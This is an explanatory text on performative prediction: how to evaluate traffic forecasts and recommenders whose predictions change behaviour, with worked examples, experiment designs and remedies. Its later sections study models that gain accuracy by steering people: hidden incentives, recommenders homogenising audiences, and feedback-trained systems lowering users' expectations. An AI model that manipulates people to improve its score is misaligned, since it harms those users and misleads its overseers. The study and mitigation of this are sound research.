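Transport researchers also judge the advice separately from the travel-time forecast. Kaysi (1992), in *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, calls guidance valid if the recommended route is actually faster than the alternatives for a driver who leaves at the same time. The advice to take the side road was therefore valid after the accident on the main road, even though the forecast was off by 20 minutes, but it is invalid on an ordinary morning.

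### Silent runs and backtests

In a silent run, the operator records the model's real-time forecasts without showing them to anyone. Drivers can't react to the forecasts, so the test leaves out the effect of their reaction. A model that forecasts 15 minutes for the side road has no error in a silent run, and one that forecasts 26.7 is off by 11.7 minutes. After release, with the gradual response, the first model is off by 17.5 minutes and the second is exactly right, so an operator who chose between them by silent run would release the wrong one.

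If drivers are still using an older app during the silent run, the test doesn't measure travel times without a forecast either. Suppose the older app already sends 1,500 drivers to the side road, which then takes 30 minutes. The silent model would score perfectly by forecasting 30 minutes, although the road would take 15 if no driver saw a forecast.

A backtest scores a model on past trips, but drivers made those trips while reacting to earlier forecasts, so the recorded times already include their usual reactions. If the old app has forecast 26.7 minutes for months and the trip has taken 26.7 minutes, a new model can match the record by repeating that number, without any information about how drivers respond.

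The backtest is misleading when the new forecasts differ from the old ones. Suppose more people drive on concert nights, and the side road then takes 53.3 − 0.5p minutes, where p is the forecast in minutes. The old app doesn't account for concerts, so it forecasts 26.7 minutes as usual and the trip takes 40. A new model fitted to the log forecasts 40 minutes for concert nights and has no error in the backtest. But after release, the higher forecast leads some drivers who follow the app to avoid the side road, so the trip takes 33.3 minutes and the new forecast is 6.7 minutes too high.

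With a straight-line response, releasing the new model changes the travel time by the slope times the change in the forecast, which here is −0.5 × 13.3, or −6.7 minutes. The new model is therefore off by 6.7 minutes on concert nights, compared with 13.3 for the old one. But with a slope of −1.25, as in the example with 5,000 followers, the new model would be off by 1.25 × 13.3 = 16.7 minutes, which is worse than the old model despite a perfect backtest.

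### Small pilots

An operator can also release the forecast to a few drivers first. If 200 drivers see the 15-minute forecast and switch to the side road, it carries 700 cars and takes 17 minutes. The forecast is off by 2 minutes in the pilot, compared with 20 after the full release.

An error of 2 minutes is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose the travel time has a standard deviation of 3 minutes from one morning to the next, and the operator compares ten mornings with the pilot and ten without. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 1.3 minutes, so the pilot's 2-minute effect is about 1.5 standard errors.

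In this example, the operator could multiply the pilot's error by ten because every car adds the same delay. That doesn't work on a nearly full road, where a few more cars can cause a jam. Larger pilots can mislead too. In a simulation of Rome by Cornacchia and colleagues, Google Maps reduced emissions when 40% of drivers used it but increased them when all drivers did.

#### How much a pilot can guarantee

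Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how far results from a sample apply to a population when the sample, the population or both react to the predictions. In one example, a company tries a new routing model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The company wants an upper limit on the model's error after the release.

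One input to that limit is the share of pilot drivers who respond. If m of the n drivers in the pilot change their route because of the predictions, the response share is m/n. The share of all drivers who would respond, s, is then probably below:

m/n + q√((m/n)(1 − m/n) / n)

For 95% confidence, q is about 1.645. If 50 of 200 pilot drivers change their route, the response share is 25% and the limit for s is about 30%. Among 2,000 followers, that limit is about 600 drivers.

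The upper limit on the model's error rises with the response share. A larger pilot reduces the part of the limit due to sampling, but the part due to drivers' reactions remains unless the response share shrinks towards zero. Retraining on the pilot's data raises the limit further, because each round can move the data further from their original state. But each round also provides another estimate of the response share. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the model fitted before anyone reacted and using the later rounds only to estimate how strongly people will respond.

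In the worst case, drivers in the pilot make the predictions more accurate and drivers elsewhere make them less accurate. If a road takes 30 minutes without a forecast and the app predicts 20, a response slope of 0.8 among pilot drivers would bring the travel time to 22 minutes, an error of only 2. After the release, a slope of −0.8 among drivers elsewhere would bring it to 38 minutes, an error of 18.

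The limit has to allow for this case because the theory assumes very little about how people react. This case seems unlikely for traffic, since drivers compete for road space both in San Francisco and in the rest of the Bay Area. But the pilot with 200 followers shows that an operator can be misled in the same way even when people don't react in opposite ways.

The theory also fits traffic imperfectly. It assumes the pilot drivers are a random sample of all drivers, but the residents of one city are not. In its proofs, the count includes everyone whose data change, but in the routing example it includes only drivers who change their route. In the two-road example, a count of rerouted drivers would leave out the 500 regular users of the side road, who ignore the app but whose trip still lengthens from 15 minutes to 35.

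The paper's calculations use records of German job seekers, not traffic data. Job seekers' chances of finding work may change if an employment office uses predictions to assign training. In one calculation, 1,816 of 60,147 people, or 3%, had some change in their records within 14 days of losing their job. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population would then exceed its error on the training data by at most 0.3, on a scale where predicting 50% for everyone scores 0.69. The changed records accounted for 0.29 of this limit and sampling for 0.01. Rodemann and colleagues call the calculation an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available.

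### A/B tests between drivers

An A/B test between drivers can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the operator shows the 15-minute forecast to only 1,000 of the 2,000 followers, and everyone who sees it switches. The table gives each group's travel time in minutes.

| Followers shown the forecast | Those who see it | Those who do not | Regular users of the side road |
|---|---|---|---|
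| 0 | – | 30 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 35 | – | 35 |

Showing the forecast to all 2,000 followers lengthens their trip from 30 minutes to 35, even though followers who see it during the test arrive 5 minutes sooner than those who don't. The side road is fast during the test only because the comparison group stays off it. The test also doesn't measure the effect on the road's regular users, whose trips take 10 minutes longer during the test and 20 minutes longer after the release.

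Cornacchia and colleagues expect such interference to make the differences between their two groups of simulated cars too small. In the two-road example, it makes a loss look like a gain.

Interference also distorts accuracy scores when two models run side by side. With the gradual response, suppose half the followers see a forecast of 15 minutes and the other half see 26.7. About 1,458 of them take the side road, which then takes 29.6 minutes. The forecast of 26.7 is off by 2.9 minutes, although it would have been exactly right if all the followers had seen it.

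### How companies score arrival times

Published accounts from navigation companies mostly describe backtests and comparisons of live estimates with completed trips. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Google had put into service. The model joins short road segments into stretches of about 20 segments each, then predicts how long a car will take to drive each stretch if it enters now or up to an hour later. Its inputs include speeds over the past half hour and averages for the same time of the week over the past 17 weeks. If drivers habitually react to Google's forecasts, their reactions affect those averages and therefore the new model's predictions.

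They first tested the model on later trips held out of the training data. They measured its root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. For stretches in New York that a car would enter an hour later, the error was 69.6 seconds with current speeds, 51.8 with historical averages, and 46.6 with the new model.

Google then tested the estimates on complete trips made during one week in January 2021. In New York, the error was 130 seconds with current speeds, 155 with historical averages and 119 with the new model. Google also counted trips on which the estimate was off by more than a set threshold, and the new model reduced these by over 40% in cities such as Sydney.

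These scores compare predictions with traffic conditions after drivers had seen Google's forecasts. The model estimates the time for a route that another system has already suggested. *DuETA* (2022), which covers arrival-time prediction at the Chinese service Baidu Maps, likewise defines the task as estimating the travel time for a given route and departure time. A good score therefore doesn't show that another route would have been slower, or that the advice didn't delay other drivers. If a forecast of heavy traffic keeps app users off a road, the log also has fewer trips to check that forecast against.

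More recent accounts also include A/B tests. *MixTTE* (2026) reports that the ride-hailing company DiDi randomly split requests for arrival times between its existing system and a new one, then compared the estimates with the actual times after the trips. DiDi scored both systems by mean absolute error and by their share of especially bad estimates.

*DSETA* (2026) reports A/B tests in Beijing, Wuhan and Xi'an, with separate results for holidays. In Beijing, the new model reduced the mean absolute error from 137 seconds to 135 on ordinary days, and from 168 to 147 on holidays. Both the old and new models had larger errors on holidays in all three cities, so a test that covered only ordinary days would have missed the hardest cases and most of the improvement in Beijing.

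Dividing requests at random works well if the estimate doesn't affect the route. A passenger who sees 22 minutes instead of 24 at the start of a ride will probably take the same route either way, so the two groups hardly affect each other. If the company also used the new estimates to choose routes, the groups would interfere with each other as in the two-road example.

### Switching a whole area on and off

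Operators can avoid interference between drivers by giving everyone in an area the same version of the app at the same time. A switchback experiment does this by repeatedly turning a change on and off for a whole system (Hu and Wager, 2022, *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*). The ten-city Google experiment that Arora and Kreidieh describe used this design, but tested a change in routes, not the accuracy of forecasts.

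A switchback can measure all three targets. Suppose the operator records a 15-minute forecast for the side road every morning but shows it to drivers only in some weeks. In the weeks without the forecast, the trip takes 15 minutes, so the forecast has no error. In the weeks with it, all 2,000 followers switch, the trip takes 35 minutes and the error is 20 minutes. The operator can conclude that the model estimates the undisturbed road correctly and the followers' reaction causes the error. Showing the forecast also raises the average trip for all 2,500 drivers from 27 minutes to 35, so it is harmful even though the model is good.

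#### Carry-over between periods

The main weakness of switchbacks is carry-over, in which an earlier period affects results in a later one. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits Cochran with the first formal discussion of carry-over in 1939.

Suppose 800 followers still take the side road out of habit on the first morning after the forecast disappears. The road then carries 1,300 cars and takes 23 minutes instead of 15. The table compares three schedules for a test of 20 weekday mornings that begins with the forecast on.

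| Schedule | Mean with the forecast | Mean without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every morning | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Switch every week | 35 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Switch every week, ignore the first morning | 35 | 15 | 20 |

Switching the forecast on or off every morning gives the worst estimate, because every morning without it follows a morning with it. Switching weekly reduces the bias, and ignoring the first morning of each week removes it. Statisticians call the ignored time a burn-in period.

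Hu and Wager show how much carry-over that fades at a steady rate can reduce the accuracy of a switchback. In a standard switchback of length T, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) without carry-over. To halve the error, an operator would have to run the test eight times as long, rather than four times. Well-chosen burn-in periods bring the rate close to T^(−1/2).

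Longer periods also have a drawback, because the operator gets fewer of them. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that a switchback can produce many observations from only a few independent assignments. If an operator randomly chooses two of four weeks for the forecast, only six schedules are possible. Even if the forecast has no effect, the operator has a 1 in 6 chance of picking the schedule that gives the largest difference. Choosing four of eight weeks allows 70 schedules and lowers that chance to 1 in 70, but recording more trips per week doesn't change it.

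Before setting the schedule, operators therefore need to know how long carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of experiments to measure this, and works out which schedules give the most precise estimates.

Testing in several areas helps separate the forecast's effect from the weather's. Suppose rain adds 4 minutes to every trip in the first week. In a town where drivers see the forecast that week but not the next, trips take 39 minutes and then 15, an apparent effect of 24 minutes. In a similar town on the opposite schedule, trips take 19 minutes and then 35. Averaged over both towns, trips take 37 minutes with the forecast and 17 without it, which gives the correct effect of 20 minutes.

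The towns have to be far enough apart that cars diverted from one don't end up in the other. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists complex interactions between regions among the conditions under which switchbacks may be unsuitable, along with large carry-over effects, high switching costs and systems that change quickly.

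### Simulating the drivers

Randomised trials of transport policies are often infeasible, as Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* notes, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the policy. In a simulation, they can run the same morning with and without a forecast and vary how many drivers follow it.

In *Simulation-Based Evaluation of DynaMIT's Route Guidance*, Balakrishna, Ben-Akiva and Koutsopoulos tested a forecasting program called DynaMIT on a simulated part of Boston's road network. A separate traffic simulator replaced the real roads and supplied the program with traffic counts from simulated sensors. The researchers blocked most of a tunnel for 20 minutes, which raised the average trip time without guidance from about 6 minutes to 11.5. Trips generally got shorter as more drivers received guidance, but got slightly longer when the share rose from 70%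 to 100%.

The simulation could show this overreaction because DynaMIT's forecasts changed what the simulated drivers did. But the researchers had to decide how drivers would react. Drivers without guidance kept to their usual routes, and those with guidance chose according to a behavioural model. In the two-road example, a simulation that assumed half the followers switched would predict 25 minutes for the side road, but the trip would take 35 minutes if all of them switched.

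A simulated test can also be too easy to pass. If the forecasting program and the simulator use the same rule for how drivers react, the program can predict those reactions perfectly, even if real drivers behave differently. Paz and Peeta (2009), in *Behavior-consistent real-time traffic routing under information provision*, criticise traffic models that fix drivers' compliance in advance. Their own experiments use one model for the drivers and another for the traffic controller's estimate of them. This shows whether guidance still works when that estimate is imperfect, but the simulated drivers may still differ from real ones.

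The routes assigned to cars without an app, which serve as the baseline, are also an assumption. Cornacchia and colleagues based them on their simulator's fastest routes. On average, these overlapped with the navigation services' routes by 57%, while the services' routes overlapped with one another by 76%. Some of the measured effect of using an app may therefore come from how the simulator picks routes for cars without one.

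Replacing simulated drivers with AI agents doesn't solve this problem. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that AI agents and people react to the same road warning in opposite ways. In one experiment, the researchers replaced numerical traffic reports with a message that included a warning. In the next round, no agent took the road the message pointed to, and the average trip took 100 minutes. The average later settled at 91–96 minutes, compared with 70–74 for agents that received only numbers. An operator who tested the warning on these agents would expect the less crowded road to stay empty, but people would take it.

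## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded for its accuracy after release

A model can have a low error after release because it predicts people correctly or because it has made them easier to predict, so an operator who rewards low error rewards both.

### Learning and steering

Let f be the model in use and h a possible replacement. As before, Err(h, f) is the average error of h on the data people produce while f is in use. Once the operator releases h, its error is Err(h, h). Adding and subtracting Err(h, f) gives:

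Err(h, h) = Err(h, f) + [Err(h, h) − Err(h, f)]

Err(h, f) is the new model's error on present data, and the bracketed term is the change in error that its release causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the error on present data "learning". They use "steering" for a release that moves people towards behaviour the model predicts better, which makes the bracketed term negative.

Suppose half of a platform's viewers watch football highlights for 2 minutes and the other half for 8, and the platform's records don't show which viewers are in which group. The current model predicts 5 minutes for everyone, so its mean squared error is 9. A new model predicts 6 minutes for everyone. On current data, it is off by 4 minutes for one group and 2 for the other, so its mean squared error is (16 + 4)/2 = 10.

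After the release, the higher prediction moves football highlights up everyone's page. Over the next few months, casual viewers get used to them and watch for 5 minutes, while fans tire of them and watch for 7. Each prediction is now off by 1 minute, and the mean squared error is 1:

1 = 10 + (1 − 10)

The new model contains no more information about the viewers than the old one, and it fits the old data slightly worse. Its error fell because the release made viewers more alike. When a model predicts the same number for everyone, its mean squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared difference between that number and the mean outcome. Each model's prediction equals the mean of the data it produces, so the whole improvement comes from the variance, which fell from 9 to 1.

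A platform can also make its audience more alike by losing part of it. If the casual viewers left and the fans still watched for 8 minutes, a prediction of 8 minutes would be exactly right. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. The recommender's accuracy score may then improve.

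A prediction's influence on people can be desirable. A system that warns drivers of an imminent crash works when they avoid the crash, which makes the prediction false. If the system were rewarded for its accuracy after release, each crash it prevented would count as an error.

### When exaggeration lowers the error

The prediction with the lowest error after release can be one that the operator knows to be wrong. Suppose the probability that a viewer starts a video is 0.49 + 0.3q, where q is the predicted probability. A prediction of 70% is then exactly right. A prediction of 85% is too high, since it raises the actual probability to only 74.5%, but it has a lower mean squared error when scored against whether viewers start the video.

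| Predicted probability | Actual probability | Squared gap | Variance of the outcome | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

A yes-or-no outcome is hardest to predict when its probability is 50%. Exaggerating the prediction moves the probability further from 50%, and up to a point this reduces the error more than the exaggeration increases it. The 85% prediction is performatively optimal but not calibrated.

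*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for yes-or-no outcomes that respond linearly to predictions. It compares an operator who minimises the error after release with one who predicts the last observed average. When higher predictions make a yes more likely and outcomes start at their long-run average, the first operator's predictions are more biased and change outcomes more. In one example, a company estimates how often its drug works, and a higher estimate strengthens the placebo effect. Minimising the error leads the company to overstate the drug's effectiveness. More patients recover, but doctors may find it harder to tell which drug is best.

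With a negative slope, the comparison can go the other way. Suppose a road would have a 70% chance of being the less busy of two without a forecast, and a predicted probability of q changes that chance to 0.79 − 0.3q. Predicting 70% lowers the chance to 58%. The prediction with the lowest error is about 59%, which leads to a chance of about 61%, so minimising the error disturbs traffic less than predicting 70% does. But if drivers respond strongly to the forecast and the operator updates it faster than they adapt, minimising the long-run error can make traffic swing between the two roads.

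These formulas assume the operator knows how people respond. In simulations where a program had to learn the response from data, its predictions soon settled near the values the formulas give.

### Does training reward steering?

Fitting a model to past data doesn't reward it for influencing people, because the outcomes in the data have already happened. In the football example, a model fitted to the log predicts 5 minutes, since 6 gives a larger error. Retraining doesn't change this, because viewers keep watching for 2 and 8 minutes as long as the model in use predicts 5. The usual fitting method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the model to lower its error on the recorded outcomes, and the calculation doesn't include how a prediction might change later ones.

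The opposing argument is that platforms also choose between fitted models. *Performative Power*, by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, contrasts training on historical data with choosing a model through A/B tests, which show what happens after a release. If the platform tested both football models for several months and kept the one with the lower error, it would compare errors of 9 and 1 and choose the model that made viewers more alike, even if nobody at the platform wanted that result or noticed how it came about.

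Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In this kind of training, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to higher rewards. If the rewards depend on what a viewer does next month, the program can learn to change the viewer in ways that increase those rewards.

Each argument is right about the procedure it describes, so which one applies to a given platform depends on how engineers train and select its models. Many platforms fit models to logs and then choose between them in live tests. These tests usually compare watch time rather than prediction error, so they reward steering viewers towards longer viewing, which may or may not be more predictable. They also reward only changes that happen during the test, so a four-week test would miss most of a change in taste that takes a year.

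### An experiment on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a model's score but the training method doesn't lead the model to adopt it. They tested whether a different training method could reveal such an incentive without changing how the model was scored.

The main method was population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. It also randomly changes training settings, such as the size of each learning step.

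#### Two small tests

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore make its later task easier by making a larger error now.

In the other test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracted half a point in that round and added a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it passed the test if it defected.

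Programs almost always passed both tests with ordinary training, but they often failed with population-based training and large populations, especially when the copying was frequent.

Some programs failed even when the copying happened after every round and the score therefore covered only the immediate result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so the extra point from that earlier choice raises its current score.

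The researchers found the same problem in Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, without any copying between programs. In 10 of 30 runs, the program learned to cooperate most of the time even though it was set to value only the immediate reward. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and a made-up first memory; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

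#### A simulated news recommender

The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Two things then change:

- The reader's type becomes more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much it likes the top article.
- That type's interest in the topic of the top article grows relative to its other interests.

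The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 copies each, with and without population-based training, and used accuracy to decide which copies to keep.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of reader. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had changed readers more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

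The experiment supports the claim that selecting models by their live scores can reward steering, even if each model is trained only to predict. It provides little evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform. The researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality. The pattern also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type of reader and on the audience changing faster than readers' interests.

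The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the models between copies of the simulated world, so that one model's influence would benefit the next model to arrive. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests, although ten programs with copying after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work for the news recommender. The researchers think it failed because the audiences had become different, so the best recommendations for one no longer suited another.

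### How far a firm can steer

A firm can lower its error by steering only if it can change what people do. Hardt and colleagues measure this ability as performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause with a given set of actions:

P = maximum over actions a of the average of |zₐ − z|

Here z is a person's current behaviour and zₐ is what it would be if the firm took action a. Suppose three viewers watch political videos for 10, 20 and 60 minutes a week. One change to the ranking would raise these times to 20, 30 and 70 minutes, an average change of 10. Another would change them to 10, 50 and 90 minutes, an average change of 20. If these are the platform's only options, its performative power over political viewing is 20 minutes a week.

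Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering. Let P be that power, measured over every model the firm could release and all the data that affect the model's score, and let L be the most that the error can change when a person's data change by one unit. If the firm fits a model to present data, the model's error after release is at most 4LP above the lowest possible. If P is zero, the firm gains nothing by steering. They also show that, in a simplified market, personalised decisions increase performative power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce it to zero.

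P is a maximum, so the effect of any one available action is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues use a study of search advertising in which moving an advertisement from second to first place added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second-place average of 0.0233. Applying this result to all users assumes that one person's clicks don't influence another's. This is reasonable for advertisements over a short period, but not for drivers who share a road.

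A firm also needs control over enough of the activity in question. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online experiment in which consistently ranking a search result lower diverted up to 66% of the top position's traffic. They imagine a website that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. They reduce the effect by a fifth to allow for the second position and estimate that Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic.

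Performative power includes both good and bad influence. A change that helps people find videos they enjoy counts as much as one that encourages compulsive viewing. Hardt and colleagues therefore suggest using the measure to identify markets that deserve further investigation, and say that showing harm requires additional arguments.

### A harmful model that ranks patients well

A model can make people worse off while its accuracy improves, even if nobody trained it to influence them. In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because the model predicts that they will die sooner. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour, and that when it treated everybody, 50 of those with fast-growing tumours and 60 of those with slow-growing ones survived for six months. If only 30 of the patients with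 fast-growing tumours survive without treatment, the model's AUC (counting ties as half) rises from 0.55 to 0.65, while 20 more patients die.

Their formal results rest on four assumptions:

- The treatment, the outcome and the single patient characteristic in the model each have only two possible values.
- Before the release, the hospital treated everybody or nobody.
- Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predictions are above a threshold, so it treats one group and not the other.
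- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, a change in AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on the treatment policy before and after release. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities for models that change outcomes.

| Before | After | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | Treat patients likely to do well | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients likely to do well | Beneficial | Harmful |
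| Treat everybody | Treat high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat nobody | Treat high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

They also ran calculations with many combinations of patient risks and treatment effects. Harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared even when the treatment effect was moderate and similar in both groups. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

A calibration check would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived after release. A model stays calibrated only if each group's survival rate matches the same prediction before and after release, which means the rate hasn't changed. Either the hospital treats the group as before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to its survival. This is why, as noted earlier, a model calibrated both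 before and after release is useless for choosing treatments.

The warning about ranking applies to recommenders, whose placements can also widen the gap between items with high and low predictions. But platforms don't start by promoting every video or none, and longer viewing is not as clearly good as survival, so the table doesn't apply to them.

Applying the calibration result to a recommender also requires an extra check. In the medical case, the two groups have different predictions, so checking each prediction also checks each group. But a recommender gives the same prediction to many videos. Suppose it predicts 5 minutes for two videos, and people watch each for 5 minutes before the release. After the release, they watch one for 7 minutes and the other for 3. The average is still 5 minutes, so the model is still calibrated even though it changed how long people watched both videos.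 To rule this out, an operator would have to check calibration separately for each kind of video and viewer.

### Proposed remedies

#### Scoring hidden predictions

An operator can limit scoring to predictions that nobody saw or used. Stuart Armstrong proposed this for AI systems that answer questions. The system answers every question, but a random process hides some of the answers, and only the hidden ones count towards its reward. The system can't increase its reward by influencing people with its answers, because nobody sees the answers that are scored.

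As with a silent run of a traffic forecast, the drawback is that the score only covers cases where the answers are hidden, but in practice people see and use them.

Hiding individual predictions also fails if earlier ones had lasting effects. If the platform in the football example ignored the model on 1% of visits and scored its predictions only on those, viewers would still watch for about 5 and 7 minutes after months of recommendations. The model that made them more alike would therefore still score higher. To remove its advantage, the platform would need a separate group of viewers whose pages the model had never arranged.

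#### Predicting the outcome of each action

A model can instead predict what would happen under each action the operator might take. Zezulka and Genin argue for this approach in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* when predictions help decide who gets a public service. In one of their examples, from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, a model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma, because hospitals had been admitting them directly to intensive care. Doctors who sent these patients home because of this prediction would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

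Suppose an asthma patient's risk of death is 5% in hospital and 20% at home, and another patient's is 8% in hospital and 10% at home. If the hospital has always admitted patients like the first and sent patients like the second home, a model fitted to its records predicts 5% for the asthma patient and 10% for the other. A doctor who relied on these predictions would give the one free bed to the second patient, lowering that patient's risk by 2 percentage points. If the model predicted each patient's risk both in hospital and at home, the doctor would see that the same bed would lower the asthma patient's risk by 15 points.

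Such predictions can also help people with different goals. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute over job training, in which some policymakers want to help the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment and others want to avoid wasting places on people who won't benefit. In their analysis of Swiss data, training tended to work better for people at higher risk, which a single risk score would not have shown. Giving those people priority could therefore satisfy both sides.

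The main difficulty is that each person experiences only one of the possible actions. Engineers need randomised data or strong assumptions to estimate the outcomes of the others, as they do when testing a recommender. There can also be very many actions. Ten videos can be ordered on a page in over 3.6 million ways. In traffic, the outcome of sending one driver down a road depends on where the app sends the other drivers.

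#### Judging by results for users

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model improves patients' outcomes. In their preferred design, researchers randomly choose which caregivers can use the model, then compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This comparison would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, regardless of the AUC. Comparing outcomes before and after release is less reliable, because other treatments or policies may have changed at the same time.

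Zezulka and Genin object to choosing predictions by their consequences. Such predictions reflect a decision about which consequences are desirable, so they can't help people who disagree about that decision. In the two-road example, the forecast that produces the shortest average trip is 20 minutes too high, so it misleads a driver who wants to know how long the side road takes. An operator could avoid this by publishing accurate travel times and considering the consequences for drivers only when deciding which routes to recommend.

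A model may also be able to influence the measure of its success. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. If a video platform rewarded its models for high survey ratings, a model could raise those ratings by finding better videos or by lowering viewers' expectations.
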